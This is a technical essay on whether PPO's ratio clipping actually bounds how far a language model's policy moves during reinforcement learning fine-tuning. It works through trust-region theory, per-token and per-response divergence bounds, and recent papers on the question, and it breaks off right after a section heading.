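# Whether PPO ratio clipping bounds policy change in language model training

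## What the clip does and what it would mean to bound policy change

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is now a standard method for fine-tuning large language models. Its best-known part is the clip, which stops the training objective from rewarding further change in a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio. Many descriptions treat the clip as a limit on how far an update can move the model. Lambert (2026), in the language model training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that PPO "bounds how far the policy can drift" from the earlier copy of the model that generated its training responses. Whether this is true depends on how the clip affects the gradient and on which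 measure of policy change "bounds" refers to.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary. The model generates a response by sampling one token at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The finished response receives a single reward, either from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks answers in mathematics or code.

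A reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what the model usually gets on that prompt. PPO therefore uses the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token or response did than expected. The original algorithm trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the expected reward from each state. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper, drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the response. GRPO keeps PPO's clip, so the analysis of the clip still applies. The main difference is that all tokens of a response share the sign of their advantage, including the good steps in a wrong answer.

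Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the model generates a batch of responses, and its weights at that point define the old policy. The trainer computes advantages and then takes several gradient steps on the same batch, usually using one slice of it (a minibatch) per step. The resulting model becomes the old policy for the next round. According to Lambert, one to four gradient steps per batch is common. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for reasoning models, takes 16. The Tülu 3 project took four for its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

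Reusing a batch saves time, because generating long responses is slow. But after the first gradient step the model in training is no longer the model that produced the batch, and the data have become off-policy: they come from a different distribution than the current policy's. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

the probability that the policy in training gives the sampled token $y_t$ in state $s_t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. A token that the model would now produce twice as often counts double. The average of ratio times advantage over the batch is the surrogate objective, a stand-in for the true expected reward. Before the first gradient step every ratio equals 1.

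### Why a trust region was wanted

Multiplying by the ratio corrects for the new policy choosing different tokens in a given state, but not for it reaching different states. If a model begins its solutions in a new way, the later states in the old batch no longer resemble the ones it will reach. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) starts from the fact that the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same value and slope at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore raises the true reward too, but the matching slopes don't determine how small the step must be.

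A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to remain a reliable guide. Defining one requires a measure of distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$, and two such measures recur throughout this literature:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Total variation (TV) is the probability mass that has moved. If one token falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and other tokens take up the difference, TV is 0.1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

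$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats thus guarantees that at most a tenth of the probability mass has moved. A small TV, however, does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If a token falls from probability 0.01 to exactly zero, TV can be as small as 0.01 while the KL divergence from old to new is infinite.

With TV in hand, Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the new policy's true expected reward $\eta$. They extended an older result of Kakade and Langford, which covered only mixtures of two policies, to any pair of policies:

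$$\eta(\text{new}) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\text{new}) - \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the surrogate, written so that it equals the true reward when the policy is unchanged. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $\alpha$ is the maximum TV between the old and new policies over all states. The surrogate can exceed the true reward by at most the last term. Any update that raises the whole right-hand side cannot lower the true reward. Since squared TV never exceeds KL, the same bound holds with the maximum KL over states in place of $\alpha^2$.

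Used literally, the bound permits almost no policy change, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant in front of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The 2015 paper therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint, maximizing the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one below a chosen $\delta$. Enforcing the constraint at every state was also impractical, so the paper's algorithm, TRPO, limits the mean KL over the states in the batch. Schulman and colleagues called using the mean a heuristic and reported that it performed about as well as limiting the maximum KL in their experiments.

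Theory for the mean version came soon after. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies Pinsker's inequality at each state and then averages, which shows that the mean TV is at most the square root of half the mean KL. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the same argument, and uses the term "trust region" for the set of policies whose mean KL from the old one is at most $\delta$. The resulting bound limits how much a TRPO step can lower performance but doesn't guarantee improvement. The direction of the KL matters little here because, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, Pinsker's inequality holds for both old-to-new and new-to-old KL.

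Language model training usually has no discounting, and with $\gamma = 1$ the original constant is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens. Its penalty is $2\,\xi\,T(T-1)$ times the squared maximum TV, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. For a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is nearly two million, so TV would have to stay below about 0.0002 at every state to keep the penalty under 0.1. People train with larger policy changes than this, so the theorems explain why staying close to the old policy helps but don't guarantee improvement at the step sizes used in practice.

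### The clipped objective, case by case

TRPO needs second-order information about the policy, which is expensive for large networks. PPO replaces the constrained problem with an objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle. For each sampled token it is

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearer end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which makes the clip range 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range the two terms are equal and the token contributes an ordinary policy gradient. Outside it there are four cases.

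| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | $(1+\varepsilon)A_t$, a constant | Zero |
| Positive | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $r_t A_t$ | Unclipped; raises the probability |
| Negative | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | $r_t A_t$ | Unclipped; lowers the probability |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $(1-\varepsilon)A_t$, a constant | Zero |

Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.10, so the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to new probabilities from 0.08 to 0.12. If the token's advantage is +1 and its probability has risen to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. The minimum of 1.3 and 1.2 is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.05, the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8 is the unclipped 0.5, and the gradient pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −1 and the probability is 0.05, the minimum of −0.5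 and −0.8 is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero. At a probability of 0.13, the minimum of −1.3 and −1.2 is the unclipped −1.3, and the gradient pushes the probability down.

So the clip acts only where the policy has already moved a token's probability in the direction its advantage favours and the ratio is past the edge of the range. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) sorts the cases the same way. The distinction affects the clip fraction, a common diagnostic, which here means the share of tokens whose gradient the clip sets to zero. A count of all ratios outside the range is higher because it includes the two cases where the clip leaves the gradient unchanged.

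The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient in those two cases. Without it, the objective would be flat for a good token that had dropped to 0.05, so there would be no gradient to raise it again. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

The drawback is that the clip does not limit the gradient for negative-advantage tokens with a high ratio. Suppose the same token, with advantage −1, rises from a probability of 0.10 to 0.50. The ratio is 5, the objective is −5, and the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is five times what it was at the start of the round. The only limit on this factor is that probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a token that started at 0.0001 could reach a ratio of 10,000. The gradient pushes the token back towards its old probability, but all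 tokens share the same network weights, so a very large gradient from one token also changes the probabilities of others.

The clip also limits probability increases unevenly across tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012, but one that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times its probability exceeds 1. This unevenness can affect entropy, the average uncertainty of the policy's next-token distribution, which falls as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. The 2017 algorithm could include a separate entropy bonus. Some language model recipes instead set the upper end of the clipping range further from 1 than the lower end, a change called clip-higher.

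### A removed incentive, not a constraint

Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that clipping "removes the incentive for moving" the ratio outside the range. They did not claim that it confines the ratio to the range, and they kept the word "constraint" for TRPO. When clipping makes a token's contribution to the gradient zero, that token's term no longer pushes the ratio further out, but it does not pull the ratio back either. The rest of the batch continues to change the shared weights, which can still move the ratio.

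Colletti and Holzinger show that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a surrogate with a KL-style penalty whose strength varies from token to token. The penalty is zero except in the two clipped cases, where it exactly cancels the token's own gradient and so leaves nothing to reverse the change in that token's probability. They present the result as evidence that clipping and KL penalties are more alike than people had assumed. The algebra is correct, but an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed strength keeps some pull towards the old policy whenever the new policy differs from it.

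On the first gradient step of a round, all ratios equal 1, so the clip zeroes no gradients, and only the learning rate and the optimizer set the size of the step. The clip can take effect only from the second step on, after any overshoot in the first. With a single gradient step per batch, it never takes effect, as Lambert notes, provided that the ratios do start at 1.

The 2017 paper describes the clipped objective inconsistently. Its introduction calls it a lower bound on the policy's performance, while a later section calls it a lower bound on the unclipped objective. The second claim is true because the clipped objective takes the minimum of the unclipped term and a clipped one. The first does not follow, because the unclipped objective can itself exceed the true reward. The divergence penalty in TRPO's theorem covers that gap. The paper's main evidence was task scores. On seven simulated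 robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the same objective with neither clip nor penalty averaged −0.39. These scores are a good reason to use the clip on those tasks, but they don't measure how far the policy moved.

Later accounts disagree about whether clipping bounds policy change. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page in OpenAI's Spinning Up teaching material, says clipping removes incentives for large policy changes but warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. Spinning Up's implementation stops a round early if the mean KL divergence passes a threshold. Lambert sets out the four cases correctly, but says in the same chapter that the clip ensures the policy cannot change too drastically in one update.

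### The policy in the denominator

The discussion so far has assumed that the old policy generated the batch, which is only approximately true in current systems. Responses for reasoning tasks can be tens of thousands of tokens long, so many developers run generation and training at the same time on separate processors to avoid idle hardware. Some responses then come from weights that are several updates old, which makes the data off-policy before any gradient step is taken on them.

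The inference engine that generates text and the trainer that computes gradients give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical, because they use different numerical precision, different low-level code and different ways of splitting the work across processors. This is called training-inference mismatch, and the distribution that the engine actually samples from is called the rollout policy. Qi and colleagues compared the engine's and trainer's probabilities on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and found that the ratios between them were highly volatile for low-probability tokens, while TV was more stable.

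What the clip limits depends on how a developer handles the mismatch between the trainer's and the inference engine's probabilities. The developer can recompute the old probabilities in the trainer. The ratio then starts at 1 and measures only the change due to training, and a separate weight corrects for the mismatch. Open Instruct, an open-source training framework, caps that weight at 2. Alternatively, the developer can put the inference engine's probabilities in the denominator. The ratio then starts away from 1, and the clip can zero a token's gradient before the policy has changed.

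### Senses of "bounded"

The claim that the clip bounds policy change could refer to any of these quantities:

- the ratio of each sampled token, which is what appears in the clipped objective;
- the ratio of every token in the vocabulary at each state, including all those that the old policy could have sampled and did not;
- the mean KL from old to new policy over states, which TRPO constrains;
- the maximum KL over states, which appears in TRPO's theorem;
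- the divergence between old and new policy over whole responses;
- the drift of the model over a whole training run.

A limit on every token's ratio would tightly bound policy change. TV at a state is half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, and Qi and colleagues use this identity to connect the clip to the trust region. If all ratios at a state lay between 0.8 and 1.2, TV there would be at most 0.1. KL would be at most about 0.02 nats, because the ratios must also average 1 under the old policy. But a batch typically contains only one sampled token for a given state, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Qi and colleagues therefore describe PPO's test as a noisy estimate of TV from a single draw, and Wang and colleagues argue that PPO does not strictly bound the sampled ratio or the KL.

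The mean KL can be small even when the policy has changed a lot at some states. If 999 states each have a KL of 0.001 nats and one has a KL of 5, the maximum is 5 but the mean is only about 0.006. A small per-token KL can also add up to a large KL over a long response, since the KL between two distributions over responses is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. At 0.001 nats per token, the total over a 1,000-token response is 1 nat.

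The clip limits drift over a whole run even less, because the old policy is updated every round. A hundred small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change. The usual way to counter this is a KL penalty towards the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. PPO implementations for language models traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss. This penalty differs from the KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested in 2017 as an alternative to clipping, which measured distance from the old policy. The reference penalty pulls the model towards its starting point at any distance, with a strength that the developer sets, but it doesn't impose a hard limit either. Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models now switch it off, which leaves no term in the objective that refers to the starting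 model.

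## Proofs about a single token and a single update

Wang and colleagues proved that clipping does not guarantee even that each sampled token's ratio stays inside the clip range. They also proved that keeping a sampled ratio inside the range would not limit the KL divergence. Both proofs are only a few lines long and show where the extra policy change comes from.

### How a ratio keeps moving after the clip acts

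The first theorem concerns a token whose gradient the clip has already zeroed, such as one with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clipped objective over the whole batch, and suppose the trainer takes a plain gradient step along $g$. The theorem states that if

$$\langle g, \nabla r_t \rangle\, A_t > 0,$$

then every small enough step moves the ratio $r_t$ further from 1. Here $\nabla r_t$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise $r_t$ fastest, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree.

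The proof uses the chain rule to show that the inner product is the rate at which the ratio changes as the weights move along $g$. The clipped token contributes nothing to $g$, but other tokens do. The clipped token's ratio rises above 1.3 if their combined gradient raises its probability, and falls back toward 1 if the gradient lowers it.

If every token had separate weights, the inner product would be zero and a clipped ratio would stay where it was. But a neural network uses the same weights for all tokens, so an update for one token can move another token's clipped ratio. This can happen even in a model with a single weight. Suppose that raising the weight adds the same amount to the log-odds of one sampled token in each of two states, and that both tokens have an advantage of +1. The old policy gave the first token a probability of 0.1 and the second a probability of 0.5. When the first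 token's probability reaches 0.12, its ratio is 1.2 and its gradient becomes zero. The second token's probability is then about 0.55, well inside the clip range, so its gradient keeps raising the weight until that probability reaches 0.6. The first token then has a probability of 1/7 and a ratio of 1.43.

If we add a third state whose sampled token has an advantage of +1 and an old probability of 0.9, that token's ratio can never exceed 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. This is below the clipping threshold of 1.2, so clipping never sets its gradient to zero. The weight rises indefinitely, and the ratio of the first token approaches 10, its upper limit. The clipped objective in this small model has no maximum at any finite weight, and the KL divergence at the first state grows without limit.

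In a real batch, the gradients from thousands of tokens partly conflict, so the theorem's condition may or may not hold for a given token. Wang and colleagues suggest that it often holds because different samples have similar gradients. In a million samples from standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, they found that it held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. The theorem covers only small steps, so how far the ratio moves has to be measured during training.

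Momentum is the other cause they name. Most optimizers move the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of the current one. With a common averaging constant of 0.9, a new gradient enters the average with a weight of 0.1, and at later steps its weight is 0.09, 0.081 and so on. These later weights add up to 0.9, so about nine-tenths of a gradient's total effect comes after the step on which the trainer computed it. This share is only approximate for Adam, the usual optimizer, which also rescales each step. When a token crosses the edge of the clip range, the clip zeroes its current gradient but leaves its earlier gradients in the average, and these continue to push the ratio outward for several steps. The theorem as stated covers a plain gradient step, so the effect of momentum is additional.

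### The first step, and rounds with only one

The clip has no effect until a ratio leaves the clip range, which can happen in a single step. Because the clip cannot act on the first step of a round, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that any trust region PPO maintains depends heavily on how the trainer optimizes the objective, and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside that region.

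Suppose a state has two possible tokens, each with an old probability of 0.5, and the sampled one has an advantage of +1. If the trainer adjusts the log-odds directly, a gradient step of size 0.2 raises the sampled token's probability to 0.525, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. A step of size 10 raises it to 0.993, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. The value of $\varepsilon$ affects neither result. After the larger step, the ratio is 1.99, so the clip zeroes the gradient and the token's probability stays at 0.993.

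Engstrom and colleagues write that the steepness of the surrogate alone determines the size of the step, which describes plain gradient ascent at a fixed learning rate. With Adam, the learning rate matters more because Adam divides out much of the gradient's overall scale. PPO implementations also commonly cap the length of the whole gradient vector. This gradient clipping is separate from the ratio clip and, unlike the ratio clip, acts on the first step. Engstrom and colleagues hypothesize that the dependence on the optimizer is a likely reason why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

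If a round has only one gradient step and the ratios start at 1, changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.001 does not alter the run. If the denominator uses the inference engine's probabilities, the ratios can differ from 1 at the start, so the clip can zero some tokens' gradients on that single step. It then only filters which tokens contribute to the update, and nothing checks how far the update moves the policy.

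Rounds with several gradient steps can have a similar gap. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes clipping on the cumulative ratio of a response so far, describes a typical setup. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generates 512 responses per round, and the trainer divides them into eight minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. Each token therefore goes through the clip once per round, when its ratio reflects only the steps taken on other responses. No later test in the round checks the effect of the token's own gradient, and no test follows the eighth step. Every ratio change that triggers the clip within a round therefore comes from shared weights or momentum, the same two routes that Wang and colleagues identified.

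### A ratio of 1 and a large KL divergence

Wang and colleagues' second theorem shows that even if a method kept every sampled ratio inside the clip range, this would not limit the KL divergence. For any given state and sampled token, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one has no upper limit among policies that keep that token's ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

For a state with at least three possible tokens, the proof is by construction. The new policy keeps the sampled token's probability unchanged and moves probability from a second token, which the old policy could have chosen, to a third. As the second token's new probability approaches zero, its term in the KL divergence, $p_{\text{old}} \log(p_{\text{old}}/p_{\text{new}})$, grows without limit. The table shows a mild case.

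| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (sampled) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4999 | 1.67 | −0.15 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 1.52 |

The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.37 nats. Each further tenfold cut in the third token's probability adds roughly 0.46 nats. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence stays finite in practice, but the clip range does not limit how large it can get.

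A sampled ratio of 1 doesn't keep TV small in general either, so the result doesn't depend only on the KL divergence's sensitivity to vanishing probabilities. TV is 0.2 in the example above, and it hardly changes as the third token's probability shrinks further. But if the old policy gave the sampled token a probability of 0.01, the other 0.99 could move to tokens that the old policy almost never chose, and TV would be close to 0.99.

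The same theorem covers the robot control tasks on which PPO was first tested, where a policy usually draws its action from a normal distribution. For these policies, the construction narrows the distribution and shifts its centre so that the density at the sampled action stays the same. The KL divergence goes to infinity as the width goes to zero.

This shows only which policies the clip range permits, and doesn't show that training moves towards them. In the example above, half of all draws from the old policy would be the second or third token, with a ratio of 1.67 or 0.0005. At the first token of a response, GRPO has one draw for every response in the group, so the sampled ratios would very likely reveal such a change. Later in the responses, the texts have diverged, and the batch typically has only one draw per state.

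### What a limit on every token would give

A limit of 0.8 to 1.2 on the ratio of every token would, by contrast, keep TV at a state to at most 0.1 and the KL divergence to about 0.02 nats. The exact KL limit comes from writing the divergence as the average of $-\log r$ under the old policy. Since $-\log r$ is a convex function and the ratios must average 1, the divergence is largest when the ratios sit at the two ends of the range, with half the old probability at 0.8 and half at 1.2. This gives

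$$D_{\text{KL}} \le -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\varepsilon^2),$$

which is 0.0204 nats at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Li and colleagues give the limit as $\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 nats. Their derivation is a second-order approximation, so the exact limit is slightly higher, but the difference is negligible at this setting.

A limit that actually held for every token would therefore be a trust region, and a fairly tight one compared with the three-token example, where the divergence was 67 times as large. It would still not give language models TRPO's guarantee of improvement, because a TV of 0.1 is several hundred times larger than Qi and colleagues' bound allows for a 1,000-token response.

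PPO falls short of this limit in two respects. It tests only sampled tokens, and it removes an incentive where a trust region would impose a constraint. Li and colleagues give an example that isolates the second shortfall, because every possible token appears in the objective. The old policy assigns 0.5 to each of two tokens, whose advantages are +1 and −1. The new policy assigns $1-\eta$ to the good token and $\eta$ to the bad one. At $\eta = 0.4$ the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which is the extreme case from the calculation above, with a KL divergence of 0.0204 nats. For any smaller $\eta$, both tokens are on the flat part of the objective:

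| New policy | KL from old policy (nats) | Clipped objective |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.9999, 0.0001) | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The clipped objective has the same value for the last three policies, so it neither rewards nor penalizes moving from the second to the fourth.

In this example, the clip works as people usually describe it if the steps are small and there is no momentum and no other states. Gradient ascent from (0.5, 0.5) would then stop just past (0.6, 0.4), at about 0.02 nats. The bound fails when any of these conditions fails, and training a language model always involves other states.

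### One draw as an estimate of total variation

Qi and colleagues treat the clip as a one-draw test of TV. This relies on TV being half the average of $|r-1|$ under the old policy, which holds because multiplying $|r-1|$ by a token's old probability gives the absolute change in its probability. PPO's condition that the ratio lie within 0.2 of 1 is equivalent to requiring the one-draw estimate, half of $|r-1|$, to be at most 0.1. The test's reliability depends on how much the estimate varies from draw to draw, and Qi and colleagues use two updates to show that it varies a great deal.

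| | Rare token | Dominant token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability mass moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Smallest possible KL (nats) | 0.0095 | 0.18 |
| Inside 0.8 to 1.2? | No | Yes |

Only the update to the dominant token passes the clipping test, even though it moves 19 times as much probability as the other update. The KL figures, which assume that the remaining tokens change in proportion, show the same mismatch, so it doesn't depend on choosing TV as the measure.

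In the dominant-token case, the estimate is also wrong on every draw, even though it is correct on average. With probability 0.99, the draw is the dominant token and the estimate is 0.096, about half of the true TV of 0.19. With probability 0.01, the draw is one of the other tokens, whose probability has risen twentyfold, and the estimate is 9.5, although TV can never exceed 1. Averaging over many draws would give 0.19, but PPO compares each token's ratio with the threshold separately, so the errors don't cancel.

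Ignoring overshoot, clipping lets the same two tokens change by very different amounts. The rare token, with probability 0.0001 and a positive advantage, loses its gradient after gaining 0.00002. The dominant token, with probability 0.99 and a negative advantage, keeps its gradient until it has lost 0.198, which is 9,900 times as much. Qi and colleagues argue that this slows learning on rare tokens and risks instability on common ones, and they propose testing an estimate of the divergence instead of the ratio. Their arithmetic is correct, but whether the difference matters for training is an empirical question that depends on how often each kind of change occurs.

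However, PPO suppresses the rare token's update at a ratio of 100 only if the token's advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, clipping does not remove the gradient, which is 100 times its starting size.

A high maximum ratio in a PPO training run is weak evidence of a large change in the policy as a whole, because a ratio of 100 on one rare token is compatible with a KL divergence below 0.01 nats. Wang and colleagues reason that if the ratio is unbounded, the KL divergence must be unbounded too. This is true in the worst case, since a token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to nearly 1.

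### Clipping as a KL penalty

Some theory is more favourable to the clip. The KL-style surrogate with which Colletti and Holzinger reproduce the clip's gradient is, for one token,

$$r_t A_t + \beta_t \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

with $\beta_t = 0$ for every token whose gradient the clip leaves alone and $\beta_t = -r_t A_t$ for every token whose gradient it zeroes. For a token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, $\beta_t$ is −1.3. The first term contributes a gradient of 1.3 with respect to the log-probability, the second contributes −1.3, and the sum is zero, just as under the clip.

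The identity holds at every gradient step, except when a ratio lies exactly on the edge of the range. It requires the trainer to recompute $\beta_t$ at each step and treat it as a constant when differentiating. Colletti and Holzinger compared the two versions on five simulated robotics tasks and could not tell the training curves apart. Two methods with the same gradients should behave alike, so the matching curves confirm the algebra and the code, but they don't measure how far the policy moves.

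If the identity made the clip equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty, a bound would follow. Let $\beta$ be a fixed positive penalty strength. Any policy that scores at least as well as the old one on the penalized objective must satisfy

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{\text{gain in the surrogate}}{\beta},$$

since otherwise the penalty would outweigh the gain. In the two-token example of Li and colleagues, a penalty with strength 1 has a single best policy at about (0.81, 0.19), 0.24 nats from the old one. Every policy further out scores worse.

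The penalty in the identity differs from this in two ways. Its strength changes at every step, so the argument has no fixed penalized objective to apply to. Its sign is also sometimes wrong for a penalty. A KL penalty from the old to the new policy raises the log-probability of sampled tokens, which corresponds to a positive $\beta_t$. For a clipped token with a positive advantage, $\beta_t$ is negative, so the extra term rewards a higher KL estimate on that token. Colletti and Holzinger describe the negative value as consistent with the intuition behind a trust region, because it opposes the direction in which the token was moving. It does oppose that direction, but only enough to cancel the token's own contribution to the gradient. The identity is a useful description of the gradient and may help in designing softer versions of the clip, but it does not imply a limit on the KL divergence.

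### Convergence proofs

A proof that PPO converges has to control how far the policy moves while the trainer reuses a batch, so it may contain a bound on policy change. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes the policy together with the critic, the network that estimates the value function. It shows that the policy approaches a point where the gradient of the true expected reward is small, up to an error floor that depends on the settings. Su, Liu and colleagues credit Jin and colleagues (2023) with an earlier analysis that kept the clip and multiple updates per batch, and Huang and colleagues (2024) with one that included learned value estimates.

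In this proof, Su and colleagues assume that the mean KL divergence from the old policy stays below a budget $\kappa$ at every gradient step within a round. They do not derive this budget from the clip. Instead, they argue that if the KL divergence is small, most ratios are close to 1, so the clip seldom acts. For example, Pinsker's inequality implies that with a mean KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, at most a tenth of sampled tokens can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2.

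The clip itself enters the proof as a source of error, because zeroing some gradients biases the update. Its contribution to the error floor is

$$8\,G^2 A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $G$ limits the gradient of the log-probability and $A_{\max}$ limits the advantage estimates. The last factor is 36 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and about 12 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so a tighter clip makes the guarantee weaker. This is an upper bound on the error, and it doesn't imply that a wider clip trains better. But within the proof, the KL budget keeps the policy close and also keeps the damage from clipping small.

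Developers can try to stay within such a budget by using a separate KL stopping rule, like the one in Spinning Up's implementation. This does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because the budget applies to the average over all states the old policy would visit, while the stopping rule uses an estimate from one batch. Su and colleagues note that a stopping rule of this kind needs its own justification.

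The theorem's other assumptions also limit how far it applies to language models. The advantages must be raw estimates from a critic, but GRPO has no critic and divides its advantages by a standard deviation. Every policy in the analysis must also give each relevant action at least some minimum probability. If all tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 count as relevant, that minimum cannot exceed 0.00001, and the corresponding limit on the ratio is at least 100,000. The finite-batch part of the error floor contains the square of that limit, unless a tighter one is available. The paper says that its constants are conservative and that its guarantees do not cover neural-network PPO without these restrictions. Its experiments are qualitative illustrations on small tabular problems, in which each state has its own stored value.

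## Proofs about whole responses and repeated updates

Even a strict limit on every token's ratio would barely limit the ratio of a whole response, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, well inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the response's ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, which makes the new policy about 21,000 times as likely as the old one to write that response. If every ratio is 0.99, the response becomes about 23,000 times less likely.

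### From tokens to responses

A response whose ratios all lie on the same side of 1 is an extreme case. At each state the ratios average 1 under the old policy, so a typical response has some ratios above 1 and some below, which partly cancel. The table assumes that at every state, tokens with half of the old policy's probability have the higher ratio and the rest have the lower one.

| Ratios at every state | TV per state | KL per state (nats) | KL over 1,000 tokens (nats) | TV over 1,000-token responses |
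|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | about 0.13 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 20.4 | above 0.99 |

In the second row, every token's ratio stays inside the clip range, as a perfect clip would ensure, yet the old and new policies generate almost entirely different sets of responses. The responses could still earn similar rewards, since many different texts can lead to the same answer, but the old batch provides very little information about what the new policy will generate.

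The surrogate objective is inaccurate for the same reason. Let $R$ be the reward of a response and $r_t$ the ratio of its $t$-th token. Averaged over responses from the old policy, the true change in expected reward and the surrogate's estimate of it are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\Big(\prod_t r_t - 1\Big)\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big].$$

For the response with 1,000 ratios of 1.01, the ratios' differences from 1 sum to 10, but the product of the ratios, minus 1, is nearly 21,000. The two values agree closely only when the changes are small over the whole response.

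A trainer could avoid this error by using products of ratios. Li, Wu and colleagues, who proposed EPIC, show that the exact weight for a token's advantage is the product of all ratios up to and including that token. This weight corrects for how often the new policy reaches the state as well as for which token it then picks. They use it to state an improvement guarantee with no penalty for length. The guarantee holds because their surrogate equals the true improvement, so subtracting any non-negative penalty from the surrogate gives a lower bound on that improvement. The proof would still work if the KL penalty in their theorem were zero.

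The difficulty is then the variance of the estimate rather than the bound. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, the squared ratio averages 1.04 at each state, so the squared product over 1,000 tokens averages $1.04^{1000}$, or about $10^{17}$. No practical batch could estimate a mean from weights that vary so much. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on long tasks, calls this a variance explosion and replaces the product with a geometric mean, which is no longer the exact correction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, keep the single-token ratio for the same reason and try to limit the remaining error.

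### Why the error bound grows with the square of the length

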